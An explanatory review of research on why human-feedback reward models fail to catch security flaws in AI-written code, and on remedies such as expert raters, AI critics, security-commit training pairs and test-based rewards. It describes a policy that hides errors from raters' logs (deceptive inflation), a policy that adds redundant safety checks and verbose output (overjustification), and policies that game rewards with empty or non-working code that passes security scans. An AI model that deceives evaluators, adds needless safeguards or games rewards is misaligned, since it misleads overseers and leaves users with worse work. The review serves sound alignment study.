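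Raters can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate the agent. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library, and a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces pages of output the user doesn't want. A suspicious rater who takes the missing entry to mean that the agent skipped the installation will push it towards detailed logging. This is called overjustification, where the policy gets the rater to underestimate it less but lowers its own true value. A coding assistant might do the same by adding redundant checks and comments about safety to simple code.

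Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems must occur under certain conditions. The log must depend only on what happened, with no randomness, and training must reach a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best. They compare it with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look it. The argument is short. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

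where the last two terms are average errors. The trained policy has the higher apparent value and the lower true value. The gap between the two errors must therefore have grown, so overestimation rose or underestimation fell. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification. The result extends to methods that train directly on preference pairs without a reward model. It doesn't say how large the loss is, and real training has limited data and rarely finds the best policy for any reward.

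### When the choices leave the true reward open

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed might try to infer the true values from the rater's choices. This is sometimes possible, but the two lookup functions show why it can fail.

Suppose a secure lookup function is worth 10 to the rater and a vulnerable one is worth −10. The rater cannot tell them apart and believes that 90% of such functions are secure, so either one seems worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. A rater who valued both at 8 would make the same choices, and so would a rater with the same belief who valued the secure function at 0 and the vulnerable one at 80. Unless some other comparison separates the two functions, the labels are consistent with all three sets of values, including the last, which would reward a policy for writing vulnerable code.

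Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. They proved that the choices determine the true values, up to a constant, if and only if there is no ambiguity. The CUDA example has some ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the choices determine only an average over the two cases. In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears because the total value must be the sum of the step values, and no other set of step values fits the same choices.

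They then tried the correction on simulated raters, in four versions of the two examples. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that included the rater's exact beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. They also proved that, where no ambiguity remains, a slightly wrong estimate of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the values. Estimating the beliefs of real people is much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that people don't hold probabilities over every possible state of a computer.

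### Seeing the code without understanding it

The rater in the CUDA example cannot see the error message, but someone comparing the two lookup functions can see all of the code, so a theory of missing observations does not obviously apply to the second case.

The proof about deceptive inflation and overjustification also applies to a rater who reads a query assembled from the visitor's text and concludes that it is probably safe. Lang and colleagues allow the rater's belief to be any set of probabilities, however badly it fits the evidence. They also note that people may fail to catch a model's lies because they don't fully observe the environment or don't fully understand it.

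The remedies work less well when raters lack expertise. If a log omits an error, the developer can show the rater a complete log, and Lang and colleagues encourage developers to let evaluators observe everything. But the reviewers who missed MD5 could already see its name. Modelling the rater's belief is also harder in this case, because the belief varies from person to person and from flaw to flaw.

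The two cases also differ in what the policy does. In the CUDA example, the agent removes the evidence, whereas a policy that writes vulnerable queries can leave the flaw in plain view and raters will accept it. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence that training can also produce misleading behaviour, but the inheritance view doesn't depend on this.

### Experts and crowd workers choose different winners

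If raters pass their limits on to the reward model, it should matter who the raters are. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* using MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts rated every pair on a five-point scale.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so for half of the data the "expert choice" depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Their labels differed on 23.6%, including cases where only one group called a tie. For 246 comparisons from another benchmark, rated by its creators and by recruited experts, the corresponding figures were 8.5% and 30.5%. Across all of MultiPref, the share of opposite winners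 ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule.

Both groups of raters ranked the six language models in the same order despite these reversals, many of which cancel out when averaged. A reward model, however, trains on the individual pairs, so the reversed labels remain in its training data. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement but did not train any.

Jha did test three LLM judges, two from the Qwen family and one of Google's Gemma models. All three matched the crowd's choices more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, counting only pairs where the judge chose the same text after the two swapped places. Developers often train assistants on crowd workers' preferences, and Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's preferences this way, which would be the kind of inheritance this view describes. But he had no information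 about the judges' training data and did not test the idea.

The evidence that the judges lean towards the crowd is also weak. When all pairs are included, not just the consistent ones, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges the difference is no larger than the margin of error. The judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, a much larger effect than the lean itself. A single independent researcher did the study, and he reports that its explanation for an earlier result failed when he added more judges.

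MultiPref is also limited as evidence about hidden technical harms, because it contains general requests and has no independent check of which answer is better. When experts and crowd workers disagree, the experts may have spotted an error or may just prefer a different style. Only two experts rated each pair of answers, so the data cannot show how often two other experts would have disagreed with them. The study shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but not that better-qualified raters would keep the labels from favoring vulnerable code.

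### Choosing raters who would notice

Defenders of preference learning reply that if the labels are only as good as the raters, developers can hire better raters. The formula makes this look achievable, because developers don't need raters who catch everything. Once half the raters notice a flaw, P is at least one half, and the vulnerable answer cannot win, however attractive it is otherwise.

A long career in programming is a poor guide to whom to hire as a rater. Years of professional experience did not predict who would find the flaws in either code-review experiment, after the researchers controlled for other factors, though the groups were so small that the experiments could have missed an effect. In the 2021 study, reviewers did better if they said that they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing code, or if they reviewed code often. Braz and colleagues found in 2022 that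 the same attention to security while coding was associated with spotting the leaking error message, but not the weak algorithm. A short test on code with known flaws would probably select raters better than a CV.

Specialists can also disagree about what counts as a harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to score 360 answers about mental health written by language models. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 means identical scores and researchers usually want at least 0.40. It was lowest for answers about suicide and self-harm, where an unsafe answer would do the most damage. The study attributes the disagreement partly to differences in tolerance for clinical risk and in views on how directive a model should be. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores produces a compromise between clinical philosophies,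 which may not match what any of them considers safe.

SQL injection is easier in this respect, because specialists who disagree can try an attack and see whether it works. They can still miss flaws outside their own field. Someone who knows databases well may overlook a weak password algorithm.

Since specialists are expensive, developers might use a few of them to guide the other raters. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests a method for estimating how much each label contributed to a reward model's performance, and reports that these estimates can expose biased labels and help non-experts label more like experts. But someone has to supply the correct rankings used to measure performance. If the ranked examples contain no flaws of a certain type, the method can't detect the harm done by labels that ignore such flaws.

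### Giving raters AI assistance

Developers can also raise q by giving ordinary raters a second opinion. In an early and influential attempt, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to write critiques of code. They used contractors from the pool that labelled data for ChatGPT.

Training a critic on human ratings has the same problem, since raters who miss a bug cannot reward a critique for finding it. McAleese and colleagues avoided this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then compared critiques of that code, already knowing which bugs a good critique should mention. Critics trained without these inserted bugs did much worse.

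The results support the claim that raters miss problems. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs.

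One of CriticGPT's published critiques concerns a security flaw in code that ChatGPT wrote. The user wanted a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with that name, so it would also open files in a folder whose name begins the same way, such as `/safedir-old`. Anyone who tested the function with an ordinary file inside the folder and another well outside it would have found that it worked.

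The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. The difference may be partly because the critic selected weaker answers and partly because its critiques were persuasive. Even so, this is direct evidence that ratings used for training contained errors that a reader could recognize with the help of a critique.

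The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT included fewer of these false reports than the critic did alone, and covered more real problems than contractors without help. But the test programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not train a new policy on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code. They warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases of their own. For example, if a critic never reports a certain kind of flaw, raters may assume the code doesn't have it. Today's models find many more flaws than CriticGPT could, which leaves fewer that are always missed but doesn't show which ones they are.

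More recent work has looked at how to present AI help to raters. After measuring unassisted raters, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and showed different parts of its output to different groups. They tested it on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI judged these sentences less accurately than people did.

Giving people only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources raised their accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy. The verdict helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, people followed it and did worse than they would have unaided. In code review, the equivalent of a quotation might be an input that makes the program misbehave, which the rater can try without having to trust the AI. This is a guess, since nobody in this study reviewed code.

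In a later round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. By then the same pool of raters had become more practised, and their unassisted accuracy across the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the full output, including the AI's verdict and its confidence in that verdict, now made them less accurate.

The most accurate system accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and sent the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people who could see the AI's evidence. This combination was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But a system like this can miss a hidden harm, because if the AI overlooks a vulnerability and is confident that the code is fine, no person reviews the code. The published accuracies imply that the AI was confidently wrong about roughly 125 sentences, about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

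## The view that the reward model was never taught or asked to score security

On a second view, reward models do badly on security because their developers never trained them on comparisons between flawed code and its fixed version, and then asked for a single score of overall quality. Public software projects already record such fixes, with the code before and after the change and usually a note explaining it, so raters wouldn't have to spot these flaws themselves. Developers can change both the training data and the score they ask for, so the failure would come from how people have built reward models so far.

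The view depends on language models knowing a good deal about security before anyone turns them into reward models. Some evidence supports this. When Liu and colleagues told Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to judge security, it picked the secure program in about 90% of CodePrefBench's pairs without special training. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did better still, yet the reward model that the Allen Institute for AI built from it scored far lower. Ordinary preference data may do little to train a model to use this knowledge, because raters' choices mostly depend on other things.

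If this view is right, a developer can train the reward model on pairs in which the secure program wins because it is secure, or name security as a criterion when the model scores an answer. Most projects have done both at once, but a few experiments separate the two.

### Pairs made from fixes and critiques

Liu and colleagues used a recipe they call CodeFavor to build the small comparison models they tested with and without a criterion. CodeFavor produces preference pairs in two ways, both without human raters.

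One method builds preference pairs from 22,469 Python commits. Llama 3 70B, acting as a critic, explains what each commit changed and discards the 8.1% of commits whose changes it judges unimportant. For the rest, it rewrites the old and new versions to make the important difference stand out, writes a request that either version could answer, and names the criterion on which the new version is better. The new version becomes the preferred answer in each of the resulting 20,641 pairs.

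The other method needs no record of past changes. Llama 3 8B, the weaker model, drafts answers to 50,661 programming requests, and the 70B critic reviews each draft. If the critic finds a serious defect, it names the criterion the draft fails and writes a better version. The better version becomes the preferred answer and the draft becomes the rejected one. The critic revised 82.1% of the drafts, giving 41,595 pairs.

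During training, the comparison model receives the request, both programs and the criterion, and learns to name the better program. Liu and colleagues included every pair in both orders so that the model couldn't learn to favour a program because of its position. They built one version that answers with a single letter and another that writes feedback first. For each version, they trained separate models on the two collections and averaged the models' weights.

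The table gives security accuracy on CodePrefBench, with security as the stated criterion throughout.

| Starting model | Before training | After, single letter | After, written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 82.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 95.7% | 90.3% |

Ties inflate some of these gains. Gemma 2 9B had rarely chosen either program before training, and it mainly learned to pick one. Llama 3 8B is a better guide because it had tied on only about 1% of the pairs. It chose the vulnerable program 19 times before training and three times after training with written feedback.

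The choice of critic matters a good deal. A Mistral Nemo model trained only on the critiques reached 95.7% when the 70B model criticized the 8B model's drafts, 89.4% when the 70B model criticized its own drafts, and 87.0% when the 8B model criticized its own. In both self-review cases the critic left more drafts unchanged, which Liu and colleagues connect to the known tendency of language models to favour their own output. A flaw that the critic misses never becomes a training pair, so the critic limits the training data much as an inattentive rater would.

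### Mining commits that do one thing

CodeFavor's models can only score programs by comparing two at a time, but reinforcement learning usually needs a separate score for each answer. Paul and colleagues trained a family of conventional reward models, Themis-RM, to produce such scores. The six models have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and are based on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models.

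The training pairs came from the same commit search that supplied most of the benchmark's security pairs. Language models proposed the search terms, and a small classifier, trained on the commits those terms found, picked out the candidates. Language models also graded each change, and a commit got a high grade only if it clearly improved the code on the criterion and made few unrelated edits. The training and test commits come from different projects, with the training commits dating from before March 2019 and the test commits from June 2019 onwards.

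A preference label doesn't include the reason one version is better than the other. Requiring each commit to do only one thing makes up for this, because the reason is then known and can go into the training data. If a commit fixed a vulnerability and also tidied up the code, it would be unclear why the new version was better.

About 127,000 of the roughly 354,000 code pairs are commits. Another 39,000 pair vulnerable programs with repairs that language models wrote, and much of the remainder concerns bugs, speed and memory use. Paul and colleagues first trained the models on more than 110,000 general pairs, to teach broad preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then on the code pairs. In 65% of the examples, a prompt named the one criterion that mattered. In 20% it listed all five, and the other 15% had no such prompt.

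Both stages use the same loss. For a single pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r) − λ log p(y_c | c, x) + μ(r_c + r_r)²

Here x is the request, c is the prompt naming the criterion, y_c is the chosen answer, and r_c and r_r are the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms.

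The first term is the usual preference loss, except that both rewards depend on the criterion, so the same program can get a high score for speed and a low one for security.

The second term makes the network keep predicting the chosen answer, word by word, while it learns to score. Paul and colleagues added it because they trained on a fixed collection of pairs, which raises the risk of the model fitting that collection too closely.

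The third term keeps rewards near zero. Rewards of 12 and 10 give the same first term as rewards of 1 and −1, since both pairs are two points apart. But the sum of the first pair is 22, which adds 484μ to the loss, while the second pair adds nothing. (In the paper's printed formula, this term falls inside the leading minus sign and would encourage large sums. The sign here follows the description of the term as a restraint on the size of rewards.)

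### How far training on security pairs helps

The Themis-RM models did better on security than any existing model tested on Themis-CodeRewardBench. Percentages in this table and the next are truncated to whole numbers.

| Themis-RM size (parameters) | Security | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87% | 77% |
| 1.7 billion | 89% | 82% |
| 4 billion | 92% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 91% |
| 14 billion | 95% | 92% |
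| 32 billion | 94% | 94% |

Even the smallest model does well on security, while performance on correctness depends much more on model size. This fits the earlier finding that many vulnerabilities in these tests are easier to recognize than ordinary bugs when a model checks for them.

The Skywork reward models, like Themis-RM, build on Qwen3, so the two families allow a rough comparison of training methods. At 8 billion parameters, Themis-RM scores 18 points higher than Skywork on security and between four and five points higher on correctness. At 0.6 billion, it scores 21 points higher on security and slightly lower on correctness. The extra training therefore made the most difference on security, as the second view predicts. But the two families differ in many ways besides their data. Paul and colleagues provide better evidence by training versions of the 8-billion-parameter model with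 parts of the recipe removed.

| Version of Themis-RM 8B | Security | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with the relevant criterion named | 93% | 91% |
| Complete, with all five criteria listed when scoring | 91% | 90% |
| Trained without criterion prompts | 91% | 90% |
| Trained on security pairs only | 87% | 78% |
| Trained on correctness pairs only | 75% | 90% |
| Five single-criterion models merged into one | 78% | 83% |
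| Without the auxiliary loss terms | 90% | 89% |
| Without those terms or the general first stage | 88% | 86% |

When trained on correctness pairs alone, the model reaches about the same security accuracy as Skywork's reward model of the same size. Training on efficiency, memory or readability alone gives a security accuracy between 67% and 70%. Training on security pairs alone gives 87%, and adding the other criteria raises this to 93%, so the criteria don't seem to interfere with each other. The auxiliary terms and the general first stage contribute less than the security pairs do.

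The recipe probably works somewhat less well than these figures suggest. The same kind of search and filter produced both the training and test commits, so a model could learn the typical features of a security commit, such as an added check, without working out whether the old code was vulnerable. The correctness-only model was also trained on commits but scored only 75%, so familiarity with commits in general cannot explain the whole gain, though familiarity with security commits could explain part of it.

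### Teaching and asking

When Paul and colleagues trained a new version of Themis-RM without the criterion prompt, it scored only one or two points lower on security, and with about a thousand test pairs, some of that difference could be chance. Scores for CodeFavor's models fell far more when the criterion was left blank, but Liu and colleagues had removed it only at test time. A model that has learned to rely on a criterion does worse when it is missing, but a model can also learn to score security without one.

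In these results, the right training pairs matter more than the prompt. Training on the full collection instead of correctness pairs raised security accuracy by at least 15 points even without a criterion prompt, and adding the prompt raised it by one or two more. The prompt can have a much larger effect on a general language model acting as a judge, as it did with the untrained Llama 3 8B. A conventional reward model may need new pairs before security affects its score much.

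The prompt's small effect may depend on how Paul and colleagues chose their test pairs, most of which differ mainly on one criterion. A model that lowers its score for any fault, whether a leak, a slow loop or a vulnerability, will rank nearly all of these pairs correctly without knowing which criterion applies. In post-training, one answer may be secure but slow and the other fast but vulnerable. A model that gives a single overall score then has to weigh security against speed, and pairs that differ mainly on one criterion contain no information about how to do that.

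Naming the criterion lets the developer collect separate scores and choose their weights. But neither team tested its models on pairs in which the secure program was worse in some other respect. Such pairs would be a more useful test of whether a developer can do without the prompt, and they resemble those in the earlier calculation, where visible disadvantages in the secure answer could cancel out the penalty for a flaw.

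### Rewarding a policy for secure code

A reward model that ranks pairs well can still be a poor guide for training, because a policy may find answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) went beyond ranking and trained policies against a learned security score, using a system they call SecCoderX.

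Wu and colleagues trained their "vulnerability reward model" on labelled code rather than preference pairs. Given one program and the name of one CWE type, the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict on whether the program has that flaw. They started with Qwen3-8B and existing collections of code with vulnerability labels. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each labelled example, covering what the code does, which flaws it might have, and whether each one is really there. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on another labelled collection, rewarding the model whenever its verdict matched the label.

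After training, Qwen3-8B had an average precision of 59.37% and an average recall of 81.20% over four tests. About 59 of every 100 programs it flagged had the flaw, and it caught about 81 of every 100 programs that did. Before training, its precision was 61.87% and its recall was 55.65%, so training made the model catch many more flaws but did not make its flags more reliable.

Telling the model which CWE type to look for helped. Without that information, precision was 53.97% and recall was 78.84%. This also involves asking the model about security, but with a more specific question than whether the code is secure.

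The averages include some weak results. On PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, precision was 50% and recall 81%. If half the test programs are vulnerable, which would fit the other models' scores, the model also flagged about 80% of the safe programs and so barely distinguished them from the vulnerable ones. Under the same assumption, it wrongly flagged about 27% of the safe programs in R2Vul, the collection Wu and colleagues had used for the reinforcement learning.

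To use the model as a reward, the researchers also needed programming tasks likely to lead a policy to write vulnerable code. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro examples of real flaws and had it generate descriptions of software projects where each might occur, then write a programming task for such a project. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types and five programming languages. Each task is labeled with the type of flaw it is meant to elicit, and the reward model checks the policy's answer for that type.

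A policy could satisfy a vulnerability detector by writing almost nothing, since an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the security verdict with checks on how far the new program departs from the one the policy would have written before training:

reward = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S)

V is 2 if the model finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the number of lines is between 30% below and 50% above the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% below, and −2 otherwise. S measures structural similarity from 0 to 1, and F is 1 if the formatting is correct.

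A program that passes the security check, has about the original length and has a similarity of 0.9 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.8 = 7.8. A vulnerable program of normal length earns 2. An empty program in the right format passes the security check but earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the policy earns more by writing vulnerable code than by writing nothing. The reward uses similarity to the original instead of testing whether the code works, on the assumption that similar code will work about as well.

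The next table shows average results on two security benchmarks for three policies, before and after this training. "Safe" is the share of programs in which the benchmarks' checkers found no vulnerability. "Functional" is the average score for doing what the user asked. The last column counts that score only when the program is also safe.

| Policy | Safe | Functional | Functional and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
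| CodeLlama 7B | 44.0% → 49.0% | 39.4% → 41.8% | 20.0% → 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 47.6% → 55.4% | 52.4% → 51.0% | 28.4% → 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.6% → 54.0% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 35.8% |

Security scores rose by five to eight points, while functional scores changed little. Wu and colleagues report a gain of "approximately 10%" on the combined measure, but this is relative to the starting score and equals two to three and a half points. Roughly half the programs still failed the security check. For one of the two benchmarks, the functional scores are based on another model's judgments, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, about whether the code worked.

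The modest gain still compares well with earlier methods. ProSec trains a policy directly on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, and in the same test it lowered the functional score of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 57.3% to 37.2% and the combined score from 32.5% to 20.5%. When Wu and colleagues removed the security verdict from their own reward, the safe share of the policy trained on it fell by about six points, almost to its starting level. The verdict therefore produced the improvement, despite its false alarms. A reward with many errors can still work if secure code earns more on average, because training averages over a large number of answers.

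Wu and colleagues conclude that secure coding knowledge is "already latent" in language models and that a suitable reward is enough to bring it out. Their method partly supports this. The policy never saw a corrected program, only scores for its own attempts, so it must have been able to write the more secure versions already. But this doesn't show that the policy also knew how to avoid the flaws that remained.

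### Flaws that the label source could not name

Each of these projects starts with someone or something that can identify the flaw. The programmer who made a security commit knew what was wrong, CodeFavor's critic had to recognize a defect before revising it, and SecCoderX's labels come from known vulnerabilities. One objection is that a reward model trained this way learns only the flaws that its label source could already identify. Its blind spots would then come from the people and models that built the training set instead of from the raters.

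Themis-RM's search terms are broader than this objection might suggest. Besides well-known attacks, Paul and colleagues searched for phrases such as "access control" and "authorization bypass". A fix for the invoice page that never checks who is requesting the invoice could therefore enter the collection if the programmer described it in such terms and the language models grading the change recognized it from a single file. SecCoderX is narrower in one respect, because its reward model looks for the vulnerability that the task is meant to provoke. If that is SQL injection, the policy may not be penalized for storing passwords with MD5 in the same program.

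The objection is much weaker if a model that learns some flaws also gets better at recognizing others. Paul and colleagues tested a related kind of transfer, between programming languages. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 Python pairs ranked 86% of Python pairs correctly across all five criteria combined, but only 72% of C pairs. Skywork's model of the same size, without that training, ranked 85% of C pairs correctly. The benefit of training on specialized pairs therefore doesn't necessarily extend to unfamiliar code, though transfer to a new language may differ from transfer to a new type of weakness.

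The most direct evidence on new types comes from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), which trains a policy without a reward model. GPT-4o wrote the paper's dataset, DiSCo, which contains about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs covering 431 CWE types. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, found problems in 37.4% of the secure versions. GPT-4o then revised the programs once in response, which reduced the figure to 12.7%.

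The study then used localized preference optimization. Secure and vulnerable programs are often nearly identical, like the two customer lookup functions. Standard training on pairs compares the probabilities of the whole programs, so the few words that matter have little influence. The localized method applies the preference loss only to the parts that differ. It trains the policy on the rest of the secure program with ordinary next-word prediction, so that the policy keeps its ability to write working code.

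With StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, the share of insecure programs on the SecurityEval benchmark fell from 56.3% to 11.4%. A standard preference method using the same data lowered it only to 32.0%. On a separate programming test, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 33.2% to 38.9%. Without the ordinary training on the shared text, the share of insecure programs dropped further, to 8.0%, but the model solved only 27.4% of the test problems.

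To test transfer, the study retrained StarCoder2 after removing from the training data every CWE type that appears in SecurityEval or a second benchmark, LLMSecEval.

| Share of insecure programs | SecurityEval | LLMSecEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| Trained without the tested types | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| Trained on all types | 11.4% | 12.6% |

The policy kept nearly 90% of the improvement without having seen a pair labelled with any of the tested types. This result looks strong, and it counts against the claim that models learn only the flaws they have been shown.

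The held-out types may not have been entirely new, however. CWE types overlap, and a model that learns to keep user input out of one kind of command has learned something that helps with others. The analysers also reported every problem they found in the secure programs, not just the one each pair was about, so some of the remaining pairs may have shown repairs for types the study had removed. CodeQL and Bandit also did the grading. A policy that learned to write code these tools accept would do well on the test even for flaws it had not seen, but might do less well on flaws the tools can't detect.

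The experiment also concerns a model that writes code. A policy can prevent many weaknesses through a few general habits, such as checking input and avoiding risky functions. A reward model has to detect when another model's program lacks those precautions, and that skill may not transfer as well to new types of weakness. A developer could test this by removing all pairs involving SQL injection and closely related weaknesses from Themis-RM's training data, then checking whether the model still scores the safe lookup function higher. Neither Paul and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such a test.

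## The view that security should be checked by tools and tests, not by preference

A third view is that developers should test whether an attack on a program works, rather than ask which program looks better. Even with better raters or better training pairs, the reward still depends on somebody's judgement of the code. Anyone can test the customer lookup function by trying an SQL injection. If the function returns the whole table, it is vulnerable, even if every rater preferred it.

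The case for this view is strong. A reward fitted to raters' choices penalizes a flaw according to how often raters notice it, whereas an automatic check penalizes every instance it detects, and the developer can set larger penalties for more damaging flaws. For correctness, developers already train code models mostly on test results. Automatic checks are also fast. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) ran a static analyser over thousands of programs in less than a minute, while a person needs several minutes to compare one pair.

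A developer can get the security signal from static analysers, tests that attack the program, or audits by specialists. A clean result means something different in each case.

### What each check can establish

A static analyser is the easiest to use because it needs only the code, but it can flag only problems that someone has written a rule for. Amazon's CodeGuru, the analyser behind PurpCode, has 131 documented detectors for Python, while the CWE catalogue lists 943 types of weakness, some of them in hardware. Liu, Diwan and colleagues collected 8,005 pieces of possibly vulnerable Python code from a database of known vulnerabilities, and CodeGuru raised an alert of at least medium severity on 1,934 of them, or 24%. Some of the rest may have been harmless code changed in the same fix as the vulnerable code, so this is only a rough guide to how much the analyser misses.

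Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, show how small a change can hide a flaw from an analyser. A website should redirect visitors only to addresses within example.com. Simplified, two of the faulty versions look like this:

```python
host = urlparse(target).netloc

# Version 1: CodeQL raises an alert
if ".example.com" in host:
    return redirect(target)

# Version 2: CodeQL raises no alert
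DOMAIN = "example.com"
if DOMAIN in host:
    return redirect(target)
```

Both versions accept `a.example.com.attack.com`, which belongs to the attacker. CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, looks for an address written directly into the comparison, so it misses the second version, which stores the address in a variable first.

Analysers also work less well on code fragments, and many answers to coding requests are fragments. CyberSecEval, the collection from which CodePrefBench took its vulnerable programs, contains 1,916 samples that an analyser had previously flagged. When Peng and colleagues ran the associated analyser on the samples themselves, it flagged only 562, because many were incomplete or lacked the libraries they depended on.

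A test runs the program and records what happens, so it doesn't matter how the programmer wrote the check. Peng and colleagues built CWEval, a benchmark of 119 programming tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWE types. For the redirect task, one test confirms that the program accepts `music.example.com`, and another that it refuses `attack-example.com`. Other tests check for effects besides the returned value. They may stop a program that an attacker could keep running indefinitely, detect access to memory outside the permitted range, or check whether a query altered the database.

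A failed security test is close to proof that a program is insecure, because it comes with an input that makes the program misbehave. But passing shows only that the program resisted the inputs that were tried. People also have to write the tests, and Peng and colleagues say that a shortage of people limited the number of tasks. For each task, they wrote a secure and a vulnerable solution to confirm that the first passed the tests and the second failed. Ordinary users' requests don't come with such tests.

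Specialists can find flaws that no rule or test anticipates. An auditor who asks what the invoice page is for will soon wonder whether one customer can open another's invoice. But the auditor's finding is still an opinion until someone demonstrates the attack. Peng and colleagues mistakenly call one version of the redirect check secure and count CodeQL's alert on it as a false alarm. That version keeps the last two parts of the address and tests whether they end in "example.com". The address `attack-example.com` has only two parts and ends that way, so the program would send visitors to the attacker. Running the benchmark's own security test on this version would have exposed the mistake.

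Large-scale audits are rare in this research. The closest example is an Amazon competition in which five university teams tried to make PurpCode and rival models produce unsafe answers. In each tournament, a team could hold 200 practice conversations with a model and then submit up to 200 attacks. For insecure code, the competition used the analyser CodeGuru to determine whether an attack had succeeded. The teams could show that people could provoke flaws that CodeGuru detected, but the competition didn't reward them for finding flaws that CodeGuru missed.

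### Why the same program must pass both kinds of test

Researchers have often tested whether code is secure on one set of tasks and whether it works on another. An empty program passes any security check, so a policy can score well on both sets by writing working code for harmless tasks and useless code for risky ones.

CWEval tests each program for both function and security. Peng and colleagues found that 80.8% of GPT-4o's programs worked, but only 50.2% were both working and secure. Function tests alone would have rewarded all the working programs, including the vulnerable ones.

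Peng and colleagues also retested SafeCoder, a method that fine-tunes a model on security fixes from public projects. SafeCoder had been reported to make code much more secure with no loss of function, but that result came from separate benchmarks for the two. On CWEval, it halved the share of CodeLlama 7B's programs that worked, from 30.8% to 15.4%, and cut the share that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working programs, the secure share rose only from 45% to 48%. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

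### Combining the checks in one reward

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, add a score for function to a score for security:

R = 0.6F + 0.4S

F gives partial credit. A program gets 0 if it has a syntax error, 0.2 if Python can parse it, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints something. If it passes k of T tests, F is 0.6 + 0.4k/T. Few programs from small models pass every test, so a reward that counted only complete success would almost always be zero, and the policy would learn very little from it. S is 1 if the Python analyser Bandit finds no problems, and falls towards 0 as it finds more.

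A program that passes three of four tests and raises no alert has an F of 0.9 and an S of 1, so its reward is 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.94. If the program uses `eval` on the user's input and the alert lowers S to 0.5, the reward drops to 0.74. A program that prints one meaningless word and passes no tests has an F of 0.6 and an S of 1, so it gets 0.76, more than the mostly working program that uses `eval`. Even code with a syntax error gets 0.4 because it raises no alert.

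Sijwali and Saha's benchmark of untrained models shows that code can pass a security scan without working. Bandit found no problems in 99.7% of StarCoder2 7B's programs, but only 20.2% of them had valid syntax and 1.3% passed all their tests. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was the most capable of the three models tested, with 14.3% of its programs passing all their tests, but it had the lowest share in which Bandit found no problems, 96.3%.

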